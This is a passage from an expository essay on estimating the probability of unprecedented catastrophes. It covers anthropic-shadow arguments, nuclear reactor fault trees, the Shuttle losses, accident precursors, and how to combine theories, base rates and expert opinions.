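Jaffe and colleagues also considered whether empty space is unstable, in which case a violent enough collision might start a change that spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. About 10⁴⁷ natural collisions of iron nuclei at RHIC's energies have happened close enough to have affected the Earth by now, which implies an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the probability that RHIC would trigger such a change.

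This bound is far smaller than those from the Moon, but it relies on human survival. Astronomers could have found a sky full of exploding stars. Nobody could have found that space had already collapsed around the Earth, so some philosophers doubt that its survival is evidence of safety. (The Moon isn't a perfect witness either. Dar and colleagues thought that a planet's conversion to strange matter might end in a huge explosion, and an exploding Moon would probably have killed everyone on Earth.)

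Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that can wipe out observers, because only survivors can look back at the record. The anthropic shadow is the set of histories that leave no survivors. Suppose that 1,000 inhabited planets each have a 50 percent chance of a supervolcanic eruption in some period, and that life survives only one eruption in ten. About 500 planets have no eruption, 50 have one and survive, and 450 lose all life. Of the 550 surviving planets, 50 have an eruption in their records, or 1 in 11. The true chance is 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high.

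Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but argues that it leaves out half of the evidence. Imagine that the inhabitants of one planet find a single eruption in eleven periods and want to know whether the true chance is 1 in 11 or 1 in 2 per period. Here is how likely each part of their evidence is:

| Evidence | If the chance is 1 in 11 | If the chance is 1 in 2 |
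|---|---|---|
| Life survives eleven periods | 39% | 0.14% |
| A surviving planet has had exactly one eruption | 9.9% | 39% |
| Both | 3.9% | 0.054% |

Among surviving planets, a record of one eruption favours the higher risk by about 4 to 1, which is the anthropic shadow. But survival itself favours the lower risk by about 280 to 1. Together they favour the lower risk by 72 to 1, exactly the ratio that one head in eleven coin tosses would give. The inhabitants can therefore estimate the risk from the record without correcting for the shadow, provided that they may count their own survival as evidence.

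Thomas defends counting our survival as evidence with a story about two observers. Jack lives on Earth, and Jill lives on Mars, where nothing threatens her. Both know how many eruptions Earth has had and that life there has survived. Jill can clearly treat that survival as evidence of low risk. Jack has the same information, except that he knows he is Jack and not Jill, and Thomas can't see how that could affect the chance of an eruption. Jack could never have observed a fatal eruption, but Thomas thinks the evidence people have is what matters, not the evidence they could have had.

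A defender of the shadow could reply that in a large enough universe some planets will be lucky however high the risk, and that only their inhabitants will survive to ask about it. In Thomas's comparison, a researcher who seeks out people aged 100 learns nothing about their diet from the fact that they are alive, while one who picked the same people at random when they were young learns a lot. The disagreement is about which researcher Jack resembles, and it depends on unsettled questions about how to reason from one's own place in the world. Thomas's case seems stronger, because otherwise Jack and Jill would have to disagree about a volcano while sharing all the facts about it. Turchin (2022) accepts the shadow but thinks its effect is limited. *A Pin and a Balloon* estimates that in most plausible cases it shortens the Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100, which still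 leaves millions of years.

In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom looked for evidence that avoids the dispute. They argued that if intelligent life takes 4.6 billion years to appear, the Earth's survival for that long can't rule out that something sterilises a typical region of space every thousand years, so they used the date of the Earth's formation instead. Suppose that habitable planets had already been forming at a steady rate for four billion years when the Earth formed. If a catastrophe struck each region about once per billion years and prevented new planets from forming there afterwards, only about 2 percent of planets with observers would be as young as the Earth. The Earth's late formation is therefore evidence that such catastrophes are rare, and Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that they happen less than about once in a billion years. Thomas considers this approach unnecessary, but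 a forecaster who is unsure about the shadow can still use the result.

### The age of the human species

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall applied similar reasoning to human extinction in 2019. According to Thomas, they assumed a constant yearly risk from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. If that risk were 7 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 14,000, *Homo sapiens* would have had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the 200,000 years or so it has existed. The true risk is therefore almost certainly lower. The less demanding rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 67,000 per year.

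They also tested whether observer selection could spoil the result. Humans may have needed a long time to become able to study their own past, in which case anyone asking the question would necessarily find that humans had survived at least that long. If this took 150,000 years and those years are excluded, the bound weakens to about 1 in 3,600. If it took the full 200,000, the record contains no information. Thomas replies that those years do count, for the same reason that Jack may count the survival of Earth, and this restores the original bound.

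Whichever view is right, the bound covers only dangers that were present throughout the 200,000 years. It is less secure even for natural diseases, because they now spread through a population of billions connected by air travel instead of small, scattered groups. It does not help with new technology. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years without causing extinction, and the same one-in-a-million standard applied to that record gives an upper bound of 16 percent a year. Physicists could use cosmic rays as evidence about collisions that their machines had not yet made, but nuclear war and AI systems have no natural counterpart.

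## Breaking an event into steps that have records of their own

An event with no precedent and no natural counterpart may still consist of smaller events that happen often. In the 1970s, American engineers wanted to estimate how often a nuclear reactor's fuel would melt. This had never happened in a commercial reactor of the usual water-cooled type, but pumps had failed, valves had stuck and storms had cut off power. The engineers estimated how often each step occurred and combined the estimates.

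### Event trees and fault trees

Reactor fuel goes on producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so pumps have to keep cooling it. Imagine a plant whose pumps run on electricity from the grid, with two diesel generators as backups. Either generator can run the pumps alone. If the grid and both generators fail, the fuel melts. (Real plants have more defences, and the numbers in this example are invented.)

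An event tree starts from an initial failure, here the loss of the grid, and branches wherever a safety system might work or fail. Only one path through this tree ends in a melt, the one where the grid, generator A and generator B all fail. The probability of that path is the product of the probabilities of the three failures, each given that the earlier ones have happened.

A fault tree runs in the opposite direction, from a failure, such as generator A not starting, back to its possible causes. Causes that are each enough to produce the failure meet at an "or" gate, and their probabilities roughly add if they are small. Causes that must all occur meet at an "and" gate, and their probabilities multiply. If a flat battery stops generator A on 0.5 percent of attempts, bad fuel on another 0.5 percent and repairs on 1 percent, the generator fails to start on about 2 percent of attempts.

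Suppose a nuclear plant melts down only if the grid and both backup generators fail. If the grid fails once every 20 years and each generator independently fails 2 percent of the time, the annual chance of a meltdown is 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.00002, which is once in 50,000 years. Nobody could estimate this rate by watching the plant, but a few decades of grid records and a few hundred generator test starts would give rough values for the inputs.

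Breaking an event into steps works less well when some of the steps have no record either. Beard and colleagues describe how Martin Hellman estimated the probability of a nuclear war growing out of a Cuban-style missile crisis. He divided the path to war into four events and multiplied their probabilities. Crises have happened, but none has led to a nuclear war, so the later steps depend on judgment. Hellman acknowledged choosing his evidence so as not to seem alarmist.

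### When one cause disables several safeguards

Multiplying 0.02 by 0.02 assumes that generator B is no more likely to fail when generator A has failed. But generators at the same plant may share a fuel supply, a maintenance crew and a basement that can flood. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several components.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) gives real examples. At the Turkey Point plant in Florida in 1973, three backup pumps failed to start automatically because nobody had installed the fuses in their starting circuits. At Kewaunee in Wisconsin in 1975, resin beads from a water purifier clogged the strainers of all the backup pumps.

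Suppose that a tenth of each generator's failures come from a cause that disables every generator at the plant. The shared cause then occurs on 0.2 percent of attempts, and each generator fails independently on another 1.8 percent. The chance that both fail is about 0.002 + 0.018², or 0.23 percent, compared with 0.04 percent if all failures were independent.

| Backup generators | Melt frequency if failures are independent | Melt frequency with the shared cause | Ratio |
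|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 in 50,000 years | 1 in 8,600 years | 6 |
| Three | 1 in 2.5 million years | 1 in 10,000 years | 250 |

A third generator would make the plant fifty times safer if the generators failed independently, but it cuts the risk by only 14 percent when the shared cause can disable all three. The more failure probabilities a forecaster multiplies together, the more the answer depends on the safeguards being independent.

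According to Bartel's history for the NRC, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (2016), the Atomic Energy Commission hired a contractor in the mid-1960s to estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. The estimates were absurdly low, ranging from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion a year. At the lowest estimate, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The commission attributed the error to the difficulty of estimating common-cause failures and did not use the estimates.

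A single cause can also produce the initial failure and disable the safeguards. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power and the tsunami it caused flooded the backup generators. For such cases, Beard and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, which are diagrams in which the probability of each event can depend on which others have occurred. They represent dependence much better than fault trees, but someone has to supply a probability for every link.

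### The Reactor Safety Study

The first full calculation of this kind was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led a team of about 60 people for three years. They used event trees to define thousands of possible accidents. They then used fault trees, with data on pumps, pipes and valves and on mistakes by operators and maintenance crews, to estimate how often each safety system would fail.

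The study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 a year for the hundred reactors expected in the United States by 1980. At the time, American reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt. By the rule of three, that record gives an upper bound of 1.5 percent per reactor per year, 300 times the study's estimate, so nearly all the evidence for a risk that low came from the trees. The study gave its probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction and described itself as unlikely to have missed an accident that would change the total much.

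Critics attacked these claims, and the NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound. They were sure that the study's error bounds were "greatly understated", but could not tell whether its core-melt figure was too high or too low. They found that the study had handled common-cause failures inadequately, and they doubted its conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. These faults would make the figure too low. But the study had also used pessimistic values borrowed from regulation and given operators no credit for improvising, which would make it too high.

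In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while the control panel indicated that the valve was closed. Designers had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but the study had found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error mattered more. Lewis and colleagues had complained six months before the accident that the NRC's priorities didn't reflect this finding.

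The study thus pointed to the right kind of accident, but its overall probability of a melt looked doubtful. Lewis and colleagues had counted about 300 reactor-years of commercial operation of large reactors. At the study's rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a melt in that time is only 1.5 percent.

The Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, defended the estimate. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* argued that the study was most likely too pessimistic and that, if it was too optimistic, it was so by less than a factor of four. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper that drew on the institute's work, compared the prediction with the record of reactors worldwide and concluded that the prediction could not be an underestimate. The largest of its three data sets included US Navy reactors, whose relevance Lewis and colleagues had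 questioned.

American power reactors have now run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years with one core melt, four times the predicted rate. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because even at the predicted rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, there was a 22 percent chance of at least one melt. Worldwide, five large power reactors have melted in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is five times the predicted rate, but Chernobyl had a very different design, and a single tsunami caused all three melts at Fukushima. The study's figure was probably too low by a factor of a few, far less than the factor of thousands or more that had discredited the contractor's numbers.

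### The Space Shuttle

NASA adopted fault trees in the 1960s but, according to Bartel, backed away from them because the resulting numbers were so uncertain. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 270 years and expected to lose only one.

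NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003. The chance of two or more losses was 39 percent if the engineers were right, and about 1 in a million if the managers were.

The managers could have caught their error by checking a base rate. Feynman reported that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 24. He thought that careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the rate a little below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. If a forecaster multiplies many small probabilities and gets a failure rate thousands of times lower than that of similar machines, they should suspect the multiplication first.

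### Scoring near misses

Both Shuttle accidents had precursors, which are lesser events that complete some of the steps leading to the feared one. Hot gas had damaged the seals of the booster rockets on several flights before the Challenger accident, and insulating foam had struck the Shuttle on flights before the Columbia accident. Feynman objected that managers had treated the safe return of flights with damaged seals as evidence that the damage was acceptable.

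Three Mile Island had a precursor too. In September 1977, eighteen months earlier, a relief valve stuck open in the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Lewis and colleagues had urged the NRC to analyse such events, and in 1979 it set up a programme to do so.

Plants send the NRC reports of their equipment failures and emergency shutdowns, and a first screening removes about 85 percent of them. For each serious event that remains, an analyst takes a computer model of the plant, marks whatever failed as failed, and leaves everything else at its usual probability of failing. The model then gives the chance that the event would have led to core damage. If staff found broken equipment before anyone needed it, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the risk of core damage while it lasted. The NRC counts an event as a precursor if either figure is at least 1 in a million, and as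 a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

Suppose the grid fails at the invented plant, and generator A doesn't start but generator B does. The score is the chance that B would also have failed, which is 2 percent if failures are independent and 12 percent with the shared cause described above. An analyst who overlooks common causes will therefore underrate near misses too.

The highest score on the NRC list is 40 percent, for a fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama in March 1975. An engineer looking for air leaks with a candle accidentally set fire to electrical cables. One reactor lost all its emergency cooling systems, and the operators kept it cool with pumps intended for other purposes. Rancho Seco in California scored 30 percent in 1978, when faulty instruments misled operators about how much water was left in the steam generators.

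Adding up the scores gives an estimate of how many accidents to expect, even for a period with none. The list has 28 significant precursors from 1973 until Three Mile Island, and their scores add up to 0.91. One core melt happened in that period of about 350 reactor-years, while the Reactor Safety Study's rate would give 0.02. From then until 2024 the list has 21 more precursors, with a total of 0.11, and no American power reactor melted. The agreement between these totals and what happened is encouraging, but NRC analysts scored the early events after Three Mile Island, when they knew what kind of accident to look for. Also, more than three quarters of the 0.91 comes from Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco.

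Travers (1998) warns in *Status Report on Accident Sequence Precursor Program and Related Initiatives* that double counting can also make the sum too high. Suppose the grid fails 10,000 times at plants like the invented one, and the generators fail independently. Both generators fail in about 4 of these outages, causing about 4 melts. Exactly one fails in about 392, and each of these near misses scores 2 percent, which adds up to 7.8 melts, about twice the true number. The scores count the combination of both failures twice, once in the near misses where generator A failed and again in those where generator B failed. Even if the total of 0.91 were three times too high, though, it would still imply a risk about 17 times the study's.

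For 1992 to 1997, Travers reports an average precursor total of 1.3 per 100,000 reactor-years. The plants' own fault-tree models gave an average of 6.2 core melts per 100,000. Travers concluded that the precursors gave no sign that the models were too optimistic but could not confirm the models' estimates. Counting accidents alone would have been much less informative, because about 650 reactor-years without a melt can only put the rate below about 460 per 100,000. But the yearly precursor totals varied almost fiftyfold. More recent totals also depend on a few events. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, two of which account for about 65 percent of the total risk.

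A score assumes that the model of everything that didn't happen is correct. For asteroids this is a minor problem. If one passes within ten Earth radii, the chance that a similar one would have hit is roughly 1 in 100 by simple geometry, or somewhat more if gravity is included. For a reactor, modeling the steps that didn't happen requires estimates of many failure rates, and the model may omit the relevant step altogether. Travers found that about 15 percent of the precursors from 1994 to 1996 involved triggers or conditions that the plants' models did not specifically include.

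### Errors in both directions

An estimate comes out too low if it leaves out paths to the event or ignores dependence between the steps. Lewis and colleagues thought no tree could be complete, and that analysts could at best show that what they had left out was small. The Browns Ferry fire shows how hard this is. It happened while the Reactor Safety Study was still under way, and involved both a fire and a human mistake, two triggers the study treated as negligible.

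Analysts can also make a total too high by adding hypothetical conditions to an event until it ends in disaster. When a hurricane cut off power to the St. Lucie plant in Florida in 1979, the reactor was already shut down. Analysts nevertheless assumed a 75 percent chance that the same thing could have happened at full power, and the event scored 3 in 1,000. A valve failure at Browns Ferry in 2010 scored 7 in 10,000. According to the NRC's *Results, Trends, and Insights of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program*, most of that risk came from hypothetical fires in which the plant's own emergency procedures would have cut off its power. Both assumptions may be reasonable, but analysts can't check them against any record of failures.

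A vivid story makes this error more likely. In an experiment in the early 1980s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations. They asked others how likely the Soviet Union was to invade Poland and the two countries then to break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, which is impossible if both groups are consistent, because every case of the longer story is also a case of the shorter one. Each added step made the story more convincing and the event less likely. (Forecasters who multiply premises about AI takeover face errors in both directions too.)

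Defenders of these methods point out that a regulator often needs to know which weakness to fix first, not the total risk. An error that affects every path equally, such as failure rates that are all double their true values, leaves the ranking of weaknesses unchanged. The Reactor Safety Study has a good record of finding important weaknesses. It traced much of the melt risk in one type of reactor to a valve problem that the affected plants had dealt with by 1978. It also identified the loss of all electrical power as a major danger thirteen years before the NRC issued a rule on it. Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis group, said forty years later that the study had missed no important accident sequence. His statement is compatible with the gaps Travers found if most of them were new ways for familiar systems to fail.

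Rankings can still be wrong when the errors are unequal. A regulator who ignored common causes would rank a third generator in the invented plant far above a flood wall that protected the first two, even if flooding caused most of the shared failures. The ranking also omits any path that nobody put in the tree.

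## Combining a theory with a base rate

Suppose a report concludes that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe. That figure assumes the report's argument is sound, and no argument can fully account for the possibility that it is mistaken. Ord and colleagues give a formula that includes this possibility. A forecaster can use the same formula to combine a theory with a base rate, by using the base rate as the estimate for the case where the theory is wrong.

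### The argument-failure formula

Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A),

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. The report supplies only P(X|A), and the reader has to estimate the rest.

In Ord and colleagues' example, the argument looks very solid, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. They assume that if it is flawed, the catastrophe still has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The first term of the formula is then about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument was flawed.

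The same formula applies to a claim that something is impossible. Bethe's claim that a bomb could not ignite the atmosphere sets P(X|A) to zero but leaves the second half of the formula unchanged.

The correction matters only when the reported probability is very small. With the same two assumptions, an estimate of 10 percent would become 9.99 percent.

### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. To forecast whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer needs a theory of gravity, a model of which bodies to include and where they are, and a calculation of the asteroid's path. The argument is sound only if all three are adequate for the purpose. If the theory is 99.9 percent likely to be adequate, the model 99 percent and the calculation 99.9 percent, the chance that at least one is inadequate is about 1.2 percent,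 most of it from the model.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age is an example of a failed theory. He calculated from the planet's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay produces heat. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft to a failed calculation, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Ord and colleagues used the Castle Bravo nuclear test as their example of a failed model and attributed the failure to lithium-7, an explanation that Bates and Chadwick have since rejected.

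There were no reliable statistics on errors in risk calculations, so "Probing the Improbable" used error rates from other fields. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff gave the wrong dose of a drug 1 to 2 percent of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying.

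Newer evidence suggests that errors are more common than the retraction rates imply. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a language model to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 published AI papers, and it found an average of 4.7 per paper. Depending on where the papers were published, 24 to 36 percent contained at least one mistake that might affect how readers interpret or use the results. Human experts confirmed 83 percent of a sample of the flagged mistakes. The model also missed 40 percent of the errors the researchers had planted in other papers, so the true number could be higher.

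Physicists make such mistakes too. *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (Tooby-Smith, 2026) translated a widely cited 2006 physics paper into a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Tooby-Smith had picked the 2006 paper partly because he thought an error unlikely, but its main theorem turned out to be false. It was one of the first physics research papers anyone had tried to check this way.

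These rates don't translate directly into P(not A). Tooby-Smith expects the false theorem to have little effect on later work, because it fails only in borderline cases and many physicists use a simpler condition that is unaffected. A forecaster who counts every slip as a failure should use a high P(not A) but a low P(X|not A), since most slips don't undermine the conclusion, while one who counts only errors that do should use a low P(not A) and a high P(X|not A). Combining the high P(not A) from the first approach with the high P(X|not A) from the second would exaggerate the danger.

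### Where the base rate enters

P(X|not A) is the probability a person would give to the catastrophe after learning that the safety argument was worthless. Ord and colleagues consider it even harder to estimate than the chance that the argument is flawed. Without the argument, the obvious way to estimate it is to start from a base rate.

Freitas-Groff's class of about 80 threatening-looking inventions, none of which ended humanity, gave a risk of 0.6 percent under Jeffreys's prior. If a new invention belongs in that class and its safety argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being fatally flawed, the second half of the formula is 0.006 × 0.001, or about 1 in 160,000. The total is almost the same whether the risk, if the argument is sound, is one in a billion or one in a trillion. An argument with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure can lower the estimate below the base rate by a factor of 1,000 at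 most.

The 0.6 percent figure is weak. A better reference class would include only cases in which a safety argument turned out to be wrong, but nobody seems to have compiled one.

One might object that doubt about an argument could just as well lower the risk as raise it. Rearranging the formula shows when each happens. Doubt changes the estimate by

P(not A) × [P(X|not A) − P(X|A)],

so it raises the estimate if the base rate is above the theory's figure and lowers it otherwise. Almost any base rate is above one in a billion. But if a theory predicts a 50 percent chance of disaster, the base rate is 1 percent and the theory has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, the estimate falls to about 40 percent.

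### The collider reviews

The safety argument that Dar and colleagues based on exploding stars takes about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent. They conclude that this would easily outweigh the argument's upper bound on the risk, which was 2 in a billion per year. This holds only if the yearly risk given an error is above about 1 in 1.5 million, since 0.3 percent of any smaller risk is below the bound.

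They also worked backwards from the number of deaths that society might accept. If the limit for the Large Hadron Collider were 1,000 expected deaths, with 6.5 billion people alive, P(X|not A) × P(not A) would have to be below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety report had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, P(X|not A), the risk given a flaw, would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without a substantial argument.

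As evidence that flaws occur, they cite the Brookhaven review, which did not allow for observer selection. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the omission after the collider had run for five years. The example is open to dispute, because the review needed no correction if Thomas is right about the anthropic shadow.

A conclusion supported by several arguments can still hold if one of them fails. Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments against dangerous black holes, based on evaporation, on the electric charge that any that didn't evaporate should keep, and on the age of dense stars. If each argument had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, independently of the others, all three would fail one time in a million. But arguments can share a mistake. If a tenth of each argument's failures came from an error common to all three, all three would fail about one time in 1,000.

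Ord and colleagues considered the objection that their reasoning would also apply to dropping a pencil, since nobody can show with certainty that this won't destroy the world. They replied that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. They also applied the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90 percent chance that they were wrong and readers should take one in a billion at face value, the estimate would be 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in 10 million.

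### Updating between rival theories

Sometimes a forecaster has two theories and some evidence about which is better. Suppose the annual risk of a catastrophe is 10 percent under one theory and 0.1 percent under the other. A forecaster who finds them equally plausible would start with an estimate of 5.05 percent.

Then 20 years pass without a catastrophe. Under the first theory, the probability of this was 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent, and under the second it was 0.999²⁰, or 98 percent. By Bayes' theorem, each theory's new weight is proportional to its old weight times the probability of those 20 years under that theory. The first theory's new weight is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.98), or about 11 percent. The risk for the next year is therefore 0.11 × 10 percent + 0.89 × 0.1 percent, or about 1.2 percent.

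| Quiet years | Weight on the 10 percent theory | Next year's risk from the two theories | Next year's risk from Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.05% | 50% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.15% | 1.9% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.10% | 0.98% |

After 20 quiet years, Laplace's rule gives a risk almost four times as high as the two-theory forecast. Its uniform prior includes the values between 1 and 10 percent, many of which fit 20 quiet years reasonably well, and the updated distribution leaves only a 2 percent chance that the risk is 0.1 percent or lower. The forecaster with two theories has ruled out everything between 0.1 and 10 percent, so when the quiet years make the 10 percent theory less likely, most of its weight moves to 0.1 percent.

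The lower figure is better only if the theories deserve that much trust. If the true risk were 2 percent a year, 50 quiet years would still happen 36 percent of the time, and the forecaster would estimate a risk of 0.15 percent, about one-thirteenth of the true figure. The estimate also depends on the starting weights. Someone who began with 90 percent confidence in the first theory would still put the next year's risk at 5.3 percent after 20 quiet years.

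The same rule applies to combining people's opinions. *Opinion Pooling*, a survey by Elkin and Pettigrew of ways to combine opinions, describes two equally expert racegoers who disagree about whether a horse called Sugar won yesterday. When a newspaper reports that she did, the racegoer who expected her to win deserves more weight in a forecast of today's race. The survey cites a theorem by Howard Raiffa, which shows that a weighted average of opinions follows Bayes' theorem only if the weights shift in this way.

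### Two ways to average

Suppose there is no track record to set the weights. One engineer puts the chance that a dam will fail this year at 10 percent, and another puts it at 0.01 percent. The arithmetic mean is about 5 percent. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. The engineers' odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 9,999. Multiplying them and taking the square root gives about 1 to 300, or 0.33 percent, which is about one-fifteenth of the arithmetic mean.

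The arithmetic mean suits a forecaster who thinks that one of the two estimates is right but doesn't know which. It gives the same result as the argument-failure formula with P(A) set to one half. *Average probabilities, not log odds* recommends it for a similar case, in which one expert says 10 percent, another says 1 percent, and the listener has no idea whom to trust.

The geometric mean is easier to defend if both engineers have already allowed for their own mistakes and each knows something the other doesn't. If the second engineer has spent a month inspecting the dam, the very low figure reflects real information that the arithmetic mean would almost entirely lose. Lowering that figure from 0.01 percent to 0.001 percent barely changes the arithmetic mean but cuts the geometric mean by about two thirds.

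The geometric mean also has a mathematical advantage. Suppose both engineers learn of a leak and agree that a leak is four times as likely if the dam is going to fail as if it is not. The geometric mean is the same whether they update their estimates before or after combining them. With an equally weighted arithmetic mean, updating first gives 15.4 percent and averaging first gives 17.4 percent. Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that this difference counts against the arithmetic mean, because they think the weights should change when evidence arrives. In this example, the results agree if the first engineer's weight rises from 50 to 57 percent.

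They also show that the geometric mean depends on how people divide up the outcomes. Two forecasters both give a 50 percent chance of no rain, but one thinks heavy rain is twice as likely as light rain and the other thinks the reverse. Using the geometric mean to combine their forecasts for heavy rain, light rain and no rain raises the chance of no rain to just over 51 percent.

On ordinary forecasting questions, the geometric mean of the odds has usually scored slightly better than the arithmetic mean. But those questions rarely involve tiny probabilities, where the choice matters most. If the second engineer's figure were one in a trillion, the geometric mean would be about 1 in 3 million, and if it were zero, the geometric mean would be zero whatever the first engineer thought. Numbers that small usually come from calculations that don't account for the chance that the calculation itself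 is wrong. The arithmetic mean therefore seems the safer default when the estimates come from untested theories. Its weakness is that one reckless estimate can make it far too high. Adding an estimate of 50 percent to nine of 0.01 percent raises the average to about 5 percent.

The order of averaging and multiplying also matters. Suppose a disaster requires two safeguards to fail. One expert gives each safeguard a 2 percent chance of failing, another gives each 20 percent, and both think the failures are independent. If a forecaster averages first and then multiplies, the risk is 0.11 × 0.11, or 1.2 percent. If the forecaster multiplies first and then averages, it is 2.0 percent. The second method treats the failures as dependent, which is reasonable here because a failure of the first safeguard would be evidence that the pessimistic expert was right about the second. A forecaster who doesn't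 know which expert is right should therefore average their final answers, although Elkin and Pettigrew count it as a defect that averaging can make independent events look dependent.

### Giving a range

The forecaster could report that the chance of a dam failure is between 0.01 and 10 percent, instead of averaging. Philosophers call such a range an imprecise probability. Elkin and Pettigrew explain it with bets. For a ticket that pays one dollar if the dam fails, the forecaster would pay no more than a hundredth of a cent and would sell for no less than ten cents. The forecaster would not trade at prices in between.

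A range shows how much the experts disagree, which an average hides. It can also avoid some problems with averages. Elkin and Pettigrew list several properties that a method of combining opinions should have, and keeping all the original opinions satisfies every one of them, while no method that produces a single number does.

A disadvantage of using a range is that it can be slow to narrow as evidence accumulates. If a forecaster keeps both the 10 percent and the 0.1 percent theories without weighting them, the range for the next year is still 0.1 to 10 percent after 200 years without an event, although the chance of such a record under the first theory is less than one in a billion. To narrow the range, the forecaster has to drop theories that predict badly, which again requires judging how much to trust each one.

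Beard and colleagues recommend a compromise used by climate scientists on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). These scientists state how likely an outcome is and, separately, how confident they are in that statement, based on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree.

### Hypotheses nobody has thought of

A forecaster can also reserve some probability for a catch-all, the hypothesis that every theory on the list is wrong, but it is hard to decide what an unknown theory predicts. Suppose the two theories with yearly risks of 10 and 0.1 percent each get 45 percent of the weight, and a catch-all gets the other 10 percent. If every yearly risk from 0 to 100 percent is equally plausible under the catch-all, the estimate after 50 years without an event is 0.16 percent, almost the same as without the catch-all. If the yearly risk under the catch-all is 2 percent,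 the estimate is 0.30 percent, about twice as high.

*Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (Hatfield, 2022) tested a method that the astrophysicist William Press proposed in 1996. The method gives every measurement some chance of being completely wrong, in which case the forecaster goes back to the prior. When several independent measurements agree, the method gives them more weight. In Hatfield's three main examples, this method and a similar one roughly doubled the central uncertainty and made extreme values many orders of magnitude more probable.

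One example was the laser energy needed for ignition, the point at which a fusion experiment releases more energy than the laser delivers. Hatfield used an illustrative estimate of 10 megajoules, give or take 1, and a prior from 2 to 100. Ordinary methods gave a 90 percent range of 9 to 12 megajoules. Press's method, which took account of two failed predictions and one successful one for earlier lasers, widened the range to between 7 and 33. In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California achieved ignition with about 2 megajoules. That was at the very bottom of the prior and below both ranges, although the wider one better reflected the uncertainty.

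### Decisions that need only a bound

A decision often doesn't require a precise probability. Suppose a dam failure would cost $100 million and a repair would prevent it. If the repair costs $1 million, it is worth buying only if the chance of failure is above 1 percent, so the two engineers' disagreement matters. At $5,000, the repair is worth buying even if the chance of failure is 0.01 percent, and at $20 million, it isn't worth buying even if the chance is 10 percent. In those two cases, the owner can decide without settling which engineer is right.

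The owner should therefore work out the threshold before paying for a better estimate. This is harder for catastrophes that could end civilisation, because people disagree about how to value the loss. A very large loss also lowers the threshold, sometimes so far that the decision depends on the chance that the argument is wrong. The bound that Ord and colleagues calculated for the Large Hadron Collider is an example, since they needed to know only whether the risk was low enough to accept.

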